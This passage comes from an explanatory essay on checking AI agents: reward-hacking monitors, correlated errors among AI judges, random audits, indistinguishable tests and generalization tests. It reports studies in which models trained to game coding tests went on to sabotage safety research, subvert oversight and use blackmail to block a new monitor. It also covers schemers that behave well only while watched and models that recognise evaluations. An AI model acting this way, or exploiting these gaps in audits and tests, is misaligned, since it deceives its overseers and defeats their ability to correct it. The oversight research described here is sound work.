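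The four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it when the model trained against them. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the most capable judge, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B, the usual judge. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

The effect of a monitor also depended on what happened to flagged answers. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but tended to make probe readings less reliable. Under the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of the runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers, so that training neither rewarded nor penalised them, kept the probe's readings reliable, although some runs still ended in hacking. Discarding answers flagged by the AI judge brought no benefit. These comparisons also come only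 from the coding task.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues redesigned the monitors. They made the monitors quicker to flag, replaced some hard training examples with easier ones, chose a more capable judge, and discarded answers flagged by a probe instead of penalising them. In the medical task, both redesigned monitors cut hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. In the biography task, the redesigned judge cut hacking by 86 points, practically eliminating it, while the redesigned probe cut it by only 9.

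In the biography task, stopping the invention of facts did not recover all the accuracy that training could have produced. With the redesigned judge, 32% of the claims in the biographies were correct, compared with 11% with no monitor and 49% for a model trained without the flaw. Wong and colleagues say that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance, though the medical judge came close.

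The successful medical probe also wrongly flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a validation test. If a developer only uses the probe to discard flagged answers from training, these false alarms mostly waste data. But if the software company used such a sensitive check to pick which agents to keep, it would lose many faithful ones, so a check that is suitable for reinforcing can be useless for picking.

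All these results come from a model with 4 billion parameters that did not reason in writing, and the researchers knew each flaw in advance. Larger models might learn a monitor's weaknesses faster, and a company would usually not know which flaw to look for.

### How independent AI judges are

Many companies use language models to check the work of other language models, so several researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Some of that excess may occur only because certain wrong answers are especially plausible. But models from the same company chose the same wrong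 answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for real accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A check should therefore differ from the agents it inspects as well as from the other checks. If the software company's grading model runs on the same underlying model as its agents, it may overlook the mistakes the agents make most often.

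A common way to express the overlap is the effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their verdicts carry roughly as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of zero this equals *n*, and at a correlation of 1 it equals one. As judges are added, it approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges would be worth only two and a half.

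In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. By the same measure, ten human judges were worth between four and six independent ones, so people's errors also overlap, but less than the models' do.

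Newer models' errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations. The table compares these panels.

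| Source | Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Several families and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

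A panel with a low effective number can still be good. Two judges that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, both err in about 5% of comparisons. Two of the small open models, which err about 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, both err in about 16%. The leading models share a larger fraction of their errors but make far fewer, so a company that wants to catch the most faults today should still prefer them. Over time, though, selection will concentrate the surviving faults in the 5% of comparisons that both judges get wrong.

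The studies disagree about whether a panel is worth its cost. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine, though the company would need trusted answers to know which judge was best. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every single judge. Hossain and colleagues state in their introduction that mixing leading and small models gave the most accurate majority vote. That was true on a set of safety comparisons, but on the set where the leading models did best, the three leading models together beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%.

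Counting correlated votes as independent can also make a chance difference between agents look like a real one. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons from one category and had ten judges vote on each comparison. When they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, they found a statistically significant winner in 79% of samples. When they treated each comparison as one observation, they found a significant winner in only 52%. In 28% of samples, the first method found a winner that the second did not confirm. That figure was 22% in a category that tests factual accuracy, but at most 2% in mathematics. A company that ranked agents by treating such votes as independent would sometimes promote one agent over another without sufficient evidence.

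Most of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, and judges may share more or fewer errors when they review long pieces of work. Forecasting results suggest that the problem extends beyond classification. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, the figure for people comes from earlier research, and any surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

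### What makes checks differ

Using models from different companies is the easiest way to diversify AI judges, but the benefit is uncertain. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. Kohli found a much smaller gap, about 0.44 versus 0.39, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a negligible gap among leading models. The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate.

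Giving checks different evidence may matter more than using different judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three companies to compare a model trained on medical rubrics with the original model. When the judges followed the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less often factually correct. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to what an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. The judges shared a blind spot because they used the same rubrics, so a fourth judge using those rubrics would probably have had it too.

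The verdict without rubrics shows that changing the judges' instructions can expose a disagreement that switching to another company's judges would not. It does not prove that the original model was better, because it also came from AI judges. At the software company, a program that reruns real payments can reveal faults that no one could see by reading the code, and the finance department sees consequences that appear in neither the code nor the tests. These checks can still miss the same fault. If last month's payments included no refunds, neither the program nor the accounts would reveal a fault in handling them.

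Incentives also differ, although this argument is based more on ordinary organisations than on experiments with AI judges. An engineer with a deadline has a reason to approve a change that looks finished, and a developer who sells agents gains from their high scores. The finance department gains nothing from a clean test report and has to correct the accounts when a payment goes wrong. The closest equivalent for an AI judge is what its training rewarded. A judge trained on the same ratings as the agents may favour the same confident style. A judge trained to find faults that people later confirmed would have less reason to favour that style, though it might also raise more false alarms.

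The company can test whether its checks really differ by planting many kinds of faults and recording which ones every check misses, instead of measuring each check's accuracy separately. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that judges share. In Eicher's simulation, too, new test questions brought no gain unless the tests also became better at tracking true value. But engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and the most dangerous blind spot is one they share with the checks. To find the faults they didn't think of, someone has to examine finished work thoroughly without knowing in advance what is wrong with it.

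## Random audits

The software company could pick the 300 changes its engineers read each week at random, so that no agent can predict which of its changes they will read. The engineers would look for anything wrong instead of checking for a list of known faults.

Random audits can deter an agent that weighs consequences, and they can reveal what an agent is like. These two uses require different amounts of auditing. Even audits too rare to deter misconduct can expose a habit shared by many copies of an agent. If audits are frequent enough to deter misconduct, they may find nothing.

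### When the threat of an audit is enough

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people who consider committing a crime compare what they would gain with the punishment, taking into account how likely the punishment is. The same comparison applies to an agent that could save effort by leaving part of a job undone. Call the audit rate *a* and the chance that an audit recognises the fault *q*. The agent expects to lose *a* × *q* × loss, so the fault does not pay if

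*a* × *q* > gain ÷ loss

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the share of changes read multiplied by the share of faults recognised must exceed 5%. Engineers who read one change in twenty would only reach 5% even if they recognised every fault. If they recognise half, the product is 2.5%, so either they would have to read more than one change in ten or the company would have to raise the loss above 40.

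The audit rate in this condition is the rate the agent expects for the particular piece of work. Suppose changes to the payments code make up a tenth of the work, and the engineers read half of those changes and nothing else. They still read 5% of changes overall, but an agent that has noticed the pattern can cut corners in the other nine-tenths with no risk of an audit. The company may well want to audit payments more heavily, but all other work needs some chance of being audited too.

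Game theorists have studied a version, called the inspection game, in which the inspector also decides whether inspecting is worthwhile. Suppose an audit costs the company 1, finding a fault saves it 100, and auditors recognise half of the faults in the changes they check. Audits pay for themselves only if more than 2% of changes are faulty. The company audits less when faults are rarer than this, which makes them increase, and audits more when they are more common, which makes them decrease. The only stable combination is a fault rate of 2% and an audit rate of 10%. Doubling the agent's loss to 40 halves the audit rate to 5% but leaves the fault rate at 2%, because the company uses the harsher penalty to save money on audits.

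The company can do better by committing in advance to an audit rate slightly above 10% and keeping to it. A calculating agent then has no reason to commit the fault. But the audits would find almost nothing, and a manager who saw 600 fruitless audits a week would be tempted to cut them.

### What an AI agent stands to lose

A person caught cheating can lose wages, a career or their freedom. The company can drop an AI agent, retrain it or withdraw its permissions, but the agent loses something only if these measures take away something its behaviour aims at. An agent that tends to do whatever keeps it in use has a reason to avoid being dropped. An agent that neglects error messages out of habit isn't weighing consequences, so its loss is effectively zero and no audit rate will deter it. Audits also can't deter an agent whose gain from a single fault exceeds its loss. If the gain is 100 and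 the loss is 20, the agent benefits from the fault even when discovery is certain, so the company has to block the action before it happens.

Audits can still improve a fleet of agents that don't care about the consequences, because the company acts on the findings. In the earlier picking example, 99% of concealed cheats and 95% of faithful agents passed each round. If audits also caught just over 4% of the cheats in each round and raised no false alarms, the cheats would lose their advantage.

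In reinforcement learning, the company can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an audit finds a fault. The deterrence condition then applies to the average reward, and the agent does not need to foresee anything. Suppose each fault earns an extra reward of 1 because it saves time, and audits find one fault in a hundred. A penalty of 20 reduces the reward by an average of 0.2 per fault, so training still favours the fault. The penalty must exceed 100 to reverse this. The company can set any penalty, but penalties this large would be rare, and many training runs in the experiments by Wong and colleagues broke down under the heaviest penalties.

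In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a falling reputation changes how language models behave. In their simulated online market, each model writes product listings for a merchant competing with others for buyers. The models see only some of a product's true features, and any feature they add that the product lacks counts as a fabrication. Telling the models to be honest had little effect, and under competitive pressure 63% to 80% of the features they added were still false.

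The platform that runs the market can't verify features. It sees only complaints, and some misled buyers never complain while some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. When the complaint rate *D* is higher than an allowance *τ*, the platform lowers the merchant's reputation, and with it the merchant's sales, by

*c* × (1 + *λ* × *r*) × (*D* − *τ*)

where *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Below the allowance there is no penalty.

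The allowance, about 7.5%, is just above the rate of mistaken complaints and protects honest merchants. They kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the allowance and 91% to 96% under four other penalty rules. *λ* was about 3.6, which makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for the most trusted merchants. This offsets an expected fall in complaints as buyers come to trust a merchant and look less closely. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of that fall rather than measuring it.

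The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose rating had dropped also received a short note reminding it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. Compared with a group that faced no penalty and received a neutral note at the same times, the penalty and the note together cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. These figures are for a note that stayed in place after the first drop. When the note appeared only after each new drop, merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their rating recovered.

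Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, but the note may have caused most of it. They report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the penalty may have mattered mainly because it triggered the note. Explaining the link between fabrication, ratings and sales in the original instructions was much less effective, leaving fabrication near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for the penalty and note. This suggests that if the software company withdraws an agent's permissions after a bad audit, the agent's behavior may change little unless something also leads it to connect the loss with what it did.

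The experimenters also told models to fabricate only as much as the allowance permitted. The models misjudged it, fabricated 47% to 77% of the features they added and lost their reputation, though they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated perfectly would mislead only 2.3% of buyers and never be penalised. If mistaken complaints were four times as common, it could mislead 12.5% without being penalised. A more capable model might therefore do less harm in this market while keeping a clean record.

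### What audits reveal about copies

An audit can reveal a fault even if the agent has nothing to lose. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and commits the same hidden fault in 1% of them. Engineers audit 2% of the tasks and recognise the fault in half of the faulty tasks they read. The chance that any given task leads to a discovery is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one in 10,000, so the chance of at least one discovery is

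1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

An agent like this will probably keep a clean record. But if the company runs fifty copies with the same habit and each does 1,000 tasks, the chance that the engineers find the fault somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

These audits would not deter a calculating agent unless the loss were more than a hundred times the gain, because the audit rate times the chance of recognition is only 1%. The audits still reveal the habit, because auditing one copy also gives evidence about the other forty-nine.

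If the company instead ran fifty unrelated agents, each with its own hidden fault at the same rate, the same 1,000 audits would expose about five of them, and the other forty-five would keep clean records. To have a 95% chance of exposing one particular agent within 1,000 tasks, the engineers would have to audit about 60% of its work. With fifty copies, they would have the same chance of finding the shared fault by auditing 1.2% of each copy's work.

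Copying an agent spreads a hidden fault quickly through the fleet, but it also makes the fault much easier to find because the company can pool audit results across copies. Pooling makes clean results more informative. With 95% confidence, engineers can rule out only fault rates above about 28% after 20 clean audits of a single agent, but they can rule out rates above 0.6% after 1,000 clean audits across fifty copies.

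This advantage depends on the copies having the same habits. If a fault comes from an instruction that only one agent received, audits of the others won't reveal it, and the chance of finding it falls back to 9.5%. A fault that occurs only with one customer's data is similarly hard to find, even if every copy would show it there. The company also has to record which model and instructions produced each piece of work, or it won't know which results to combine.

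The company then has to act on the finding for every copy. If it drops only the agent that was caught, the other forty-nine keep their clean records despite having the same habit. But false alarms also accumulate across copies. If auditors wrongly report a fault in 1% of sound work, 1,000 audits produce about ten false findings alongside the five real ones expected here. A second engineer should therefore confirm a finding before the company withdraws all fifty agents.

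### Tests that an agent cannot tell from the task

The company can also give an agent the same task many times, restoring it to a saved state each time so that it does not remember the other attempts. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses mathematically what a principal could gain by doing this. The scheme tests the agent before deployment on tasks it cannot distinguish from the real one, whereas a random audit examines real work after the agent has done it.

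In their model, the agent is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal doesn't know which. The agent chooses between a good action, which the principal wants, and a bad one. If the principal deploys a misaligned agent, the agent gains *R* by taking the bad action and loses 1 by taking the good one. If the principal doesn't deploy the agent, both get nothing. The principal has no other way to punish the agent.

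If the agent can recognise a test, the tests are useless, because a misaligned agent behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards. If it can't, it must behave in the same way in the tests and in the real task. Suppose the principal runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned agent that always behaves well will be deployed, but will then behave well in the real task too and lose 1. One that always behaves badly will never be deployed. Its best option is to choose at random, taking the good action each time with probability

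*N* ÷ (*N* + 1) × *R* ÷ (*R* + 1)

The table shows the result for *R* = 4.

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

With more tests, a misaligned agent behaves better in each one because any given attempt is more likely to be a test, but its chance of passing them all still falls. An aligned agent always passes, so with enough tests the principal can screen out nearly every misaligned agent.

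The principal can also use the tests for discipline, which means deploying misaligned agents but inducing them to behave well most of the time. It promises to deploy any agent that takes the good action in a large enough share of many tests. With *R* = 4, a misaligned agent will accept a required share of up to 80%, because above that it would be better off not being deployed. If the principal requires 80%, the agent will also take the good action in the real task about 80% of the time. If a good action is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one −1, deploying this agent yields an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with zero for not deploying it. If a bad action is worth −4 or less, screening is better.

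Discipline works only if the principal can commit to its policy. Once the principal expects a misaligned agent to behave well 80% of the time, it would rather deploy that agent whatever the tests show. An agent that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Screening does not have this problem, because the principal does not want to deploy an agent that has failed.

A principal that can't erase the agent's memory could choose the number of tests at random, so that the agent doesn't know when testing has ended. Chen and colleagues show that this works as well as erasing its memory if the principal commits to following the result of the draw. Without that commitment, randomizing is useless. At some point in the sequence, a misaligned agent would certainly take the bad action, and the draw may require the principal to deploy the agent at that point. A principal that knows this and seriously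 doubts the agent will refuse to deploy it then.

The scheme can also work when the agent has some clues about whether a situation is real, provided there are enough tests and every clue it might see in deployment also appears in some of them. But if an agent misbehaves only when it sees a clue that appears in one test in a hundred, the principal needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If the clue appears only in deployment, no number of tests will catch the agent. This is a practical concern because models can recognise staged tests.

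Chen and colleagues deliberately assume a difficult kind of misalignment, in which the agent would rather not be deployed than be deployed and have to behave well. If the agent had the opposite preference, the principal could get it to behave well every time. But they note that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it knows that another agent with similar preferences could be deployed after it fails. Such an agent loses little by failing a test if its successor will pursue the same goal.

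The scheme suits only tasks that the principal can imitate convincingly and test without real consequences, and whose results it can judge. The software company could meet these conditions for a small repair by restoring an old version of its code, but would struggle to meet them for a month-long project that involves customers. A random audit of the real project needs no imitation, but it may find a fault only after the fault has done damage.

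### Audits of people

How agents respond to audits is an assumption in the models, but economists have measured how people respond in large experiments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. Once the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug samples from them and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had really cost. They then compared this estimate with what the village claimed to have spent.

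About 28% of the reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual low chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken estimates the effect at around eight percentage points, a reduction of roughly 30%. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, which suggests that the reduction came from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections that auditors imposed.

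The effect is substantial, but almost a fifth of the money was still missing after the audit rate had risen twenty-five-fold. The deterrence condition helps explain why so much was still missing. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures, such as missing receipts, rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare, so even officials who were sure to be audited had only a small chance of a serious loss. In audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years, and so had more to lose, missing spending fell to about 6%.

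The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring, which auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the roads, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with favours to relatives, though they may also have hired relatives to get better work.

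In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors who had reason to misreport because the plants they audited hired and paid them. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to have private auditors measure their emissions. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

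Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met a pollution standard. The reforms cut false reports by 80% and led plants to lower their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the random rechecks contributed. But some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so an auditor's record under one set of incentives was a poor guide to its conduct under another.

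Audits can also make people avoid procedures that give auditors more to inspect. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) studied public purchasing in Chile with a regression discontinuity analysis, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Audits led public bodies to hold fewer auctions. They also reduced competition among suppliers and made small, local and existing suppliers more likely to win contracts. Auctions are more transparent than contracts awarded directly to a chosen supplier, but they involve more steps. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many infractions. The shift towards direct contracts goes against the aims of the purchasing rules that the audits are meant to enforce, as the Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire* points out.

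The software company could make the same mistake. Suppose some agents record every decision, so auditors can check twenty steps per change, while others record so little that auditors can check only eight. If each step has a 1% chance of an infraction, auditors will find at least one in 18% of the well-documented changes and 8% of the poorly documented ones. If the company drops an agent after any infraction, the odds that a remaining agent is poorly documented would double in about six rounds, even though both kinds commit infractions at the same rate per step. The company could avoid this by counting infractions per step checked and treating missing records as a fault.

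### Where random audits fall short

Random selection does not help auditors recognise a fault when they see one. In the example of fifty copies, engineers recognised half of faults, and the result depended on each faulty task giving them a fresh chance. Suppose instead that they always recognise half of all kinds of fault and never recognise the other half. The chance of catching a single agent is almost unchanged, at about 9%. For fifty copies, the chance can't rise above 50%, however many tasks the engineers audit, because if they can't recognise the kind of fault the copies share, they will miss it in every copy.

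The company should therefore prefer a few thorough audits to many quick ones when faults are hard to see. An engineer who spends a day rerunning a change with unusual data and tracing what happens afterwards may find faults that no amount of reading would reveal. If a quick reading sometimes catches the faults, doing more quick readings may be a better use of the same time.

Audits also tend to become less frequent as an agent's reputation grows, as under the graduated authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose. If the engineers go from reading one change in twenty to one in a hundred and recognise every fault in the changes they read, the loss needed to deter a gain of 1 rises from 20 to 100. Promotion may also raise the gain, since permission to alter the live product gives an agent more opportunities. If the gain becomes 5, the loss must exceed 500. A trusted agent may have more to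 lose, but the company has no reason to expect its loss to grow that fast. The harsher penalties for trusted merchants in the study by Yang and colleagues address part of this problem, but they don't deter faults that nobody reports. A minimum audit rate that applies regardless of reputation would address the problem more directly.

The auditors have incentives too, and nobody may notice if an engineer skims a change before approving it. The Gujarat experiment suggests having someone else recheck a random share of the audits. If a second engineer reread 60 of the 300 changes each week without seeing the first verdict, the company would learn how often its auditors miss faults that a colleague can see.

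Paying auditors for accuracy may not be enough alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel, sampling and analysis. The best-paid auditors received only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, so on pay alone an auditor could have earned more by skipping the work. Auditors still became more accurate, perhaps because they feared losing their certification or future assignments. The engineers who rechecked their work came from colleges that were never allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they had no prospect of being hired by the plants and no reason to please them.

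## Tests of generalization

A principal can run tests of generalization, which put an agent in situations unlike those in its track record, instead of waiting for an audit to find a fault in real work. Agents that are faithful and agents that only appear faithful look alike in situations already checked, so any difference between them has to appear in other situations.

### Where to look for a difference

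The software company could test an agent in four ways. It could set *new tasks* that no earlier check covered, such as moving a payments agent to the customer database. It could raise the *stakes*, for instance by leaving a password to all the company's servers within the agent's reach. It could make *monitoring seem absent* by telling the agent that nobody will review a job and then reviewing it. Or it could apply a *held-out check*, whose results it never uses to train agents and uses rarely, or only once, to pick them.

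What each change reveals depends on the agent's motives. The table uses the motives from the behavioural selection model.

| What changes | Fitness-seeking | Scheming | Mixture of narrow motives | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Works well if it expects a score | Works well while it suspects a check | Goes wrong where its habits don't fit | Works as well as it can |
| New stakes | Does harm if that earns reward or keeps it in use | Does harm only if the prize seems real and worth the risk | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
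| Monitoring seems absent | Neglects whatever can't affect its score | Misbehaves only if it believes nobody is watching | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
| Held-out check | Fails where it relied on flaws in the old checks | Fails if it didn't expect the check | Fails where its habits neglect what the check covers | Passes, apart from honest mistakes |

New tasks are a good way to expose narrow habits, but a faithful agent may also do badly on them because it lacks experience. To tell which explanation is right, the company can give the agent similar jobs with and without a reviewer apparently watching, since only unfaithfulness makes the agent do worse when unwatched. If an agent leaves a serious fault in 2% of watched jobs and 10% of unwatched ones, the company needs about 140 jobs of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

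Some agents with different motives give the same results in every behavioural test. A schemer that treats each situation as a possible test until it is certain otherwise will behave exactly like a faithful agent. So will a fitness-seeker that believes someone will eventually score all its work. The schemer and the fitness-seeker also behave like each other, unless the company offers a reward for harmful conduct and the fitness-seeker believes the offer. An agent with a mixture of narrow motives may also match a faithful agent in every test, though that is a problem only if it later meets a situation its habits don't fit. Telling such agents apart takes evidence beyond their behaviour, such as how the developer trained them or what their internal computations represent.

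### How reuse spoils a held-out check

In the earlier example, concealed cheats made up about 40% of the fleet after fifty rounds of selection. Suppose a company with 600 faithful agents and 400 concealed cheats introduces a held-out check that passes 95% of the faithful agents and 30% of the cheats. It keeps 570 faithful agents and 120 cheats, so the cheats' share falls to about 17%. If repeated use later raises the cheats' pass rate to 90%, the same check applied to the same starting mix would keep 360 cheats, and their share would be about 39%, almost the same as without the check.

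The cheats' pass rate can rise even if no agent learns anything about the check. Suppose the 120 cheats passed because the check never detects their particular faults. If the company runs the same check again, all 120 will pass, while another 5% of the faithful agents will fail, so the cheats' share will rise slightly to 18%. A different check that was equally strict but missed different faults would have cut it to 6%. If the company then copies the survivors, and these copies make up six out of every seven cheats in a later pool, 90% of the cheats in that pool will pass.

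*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which selection had this effect on simulated organisms. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that replicated quickly, so they measured replication during particular test episodes. The population evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly otherwise. Weeds are another of the paper's examples. A farmer removes the plants that look like weeds, so the weeds that remain increasingly look like crops, although no plant intends to deceive anyone.

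Engineers can make a held-out check unreliable without meaning to. If they try several prompts and training methods and keep whichever does best on the check, they are selecting for versions that pass it. If ten unfaithful versions each have an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass. Training on the results makes the check unreliable faster than selection does, because it changes the agents that fail.

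The company therefore has to ration the check. It could turn 400 past incidents into test jobs, divide them into ten sets of forty, and use one set for each major promotion. The agents' builders would learn only whether an agent passed, not which jobs it failed. The company would record every attempt, so that a pass on the tenth try isn't treated as a pass on the first. After using a set, the company could add it to the ordinary checks, where it would still catch many faults.

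Small sets, however, often miss agents that rarely misbehave. An agent that misbehaves in one job out of ten has a 98.5% chance of doing so at least once in a set of forty, but the chance is only 33% for one that misbehaves in one job out of a hundred. Larger sets would catch more of these agents but use up the supply of incidents sooner. Claims that nobody is watching also become less effective over time, since agents that learn from earlier transcripts may find out that such claims are usually false.

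### Reward hacking that spreads to other conduct

Tests in new situations can be useful because an agent trained on a flawed reward can learn more than how to exploit the flaw. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose checks the models could game. As *Shallow Beliefs* recounts, the models that learned to game them also cooperated with malicious actors, tried to subvert oversight, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

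Later safety training fixed the model's behavior in chat but not in agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues treat this as an early case of "conditional misalignment", in which a model misbehaves only in certain contexts. A company that tested such a model only in conversation would have missed the misbehavior and promoted the model.

*Shallow Beliefs* also describes an independent replication with a publicly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. The experimenters trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so the model could earn reward only by hacking. They then looked for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its developer from introducing a new monitor. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's trading. An automated auditor also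 held varied conversations with the model.

Misconduct rose in these tests at about the point in training when the model began to hack, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never hacked, even though the inoculated models hacked too. The effect may depend on the model, since *Shallow Beliefs* notes that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

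The experimenters also tried to prevent the spread by changing the model's beliefs beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tasks. The model then endorsed hacking in direct questions, related tasks and debates, even when challenged. This training should have worked like inoculation, but models that learned to hack after it misbehaved more than models that learned to hack without it. On a combined measure, the four runs with the training scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary hacking runs. The model's stated views on hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

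The evidence that good conduct generalizes is weaker. In another experiment, the documents linked hacking to ethical positions that the model did not already associate with it, and models trained to hack then expressed those positions. Developers may therefore be able to steer generalization by adding a new association, but have more trouble replacing an old one. *Shallow Beliefs* also cites work by Korbak and colleagues (2026) on early training with material about good behaviour. The benefits often disappeared during later training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

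New situations can reveal a fault even when they are close to the training material. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Tests limited to distant topics would have missed this, so the company should also test agents on harmless jobs that resemble the ones where earlier versions went wrong.

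### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests lose value if the agent can tell them from real work. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, measured by how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025). The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios, and the model had often recognised that it was being tested.

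How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how well it can recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. When the institute used new methods to make the tests realistic, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. But when the institute showed it pairs of real and synthetic material and asked which was real, it chose correctly 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

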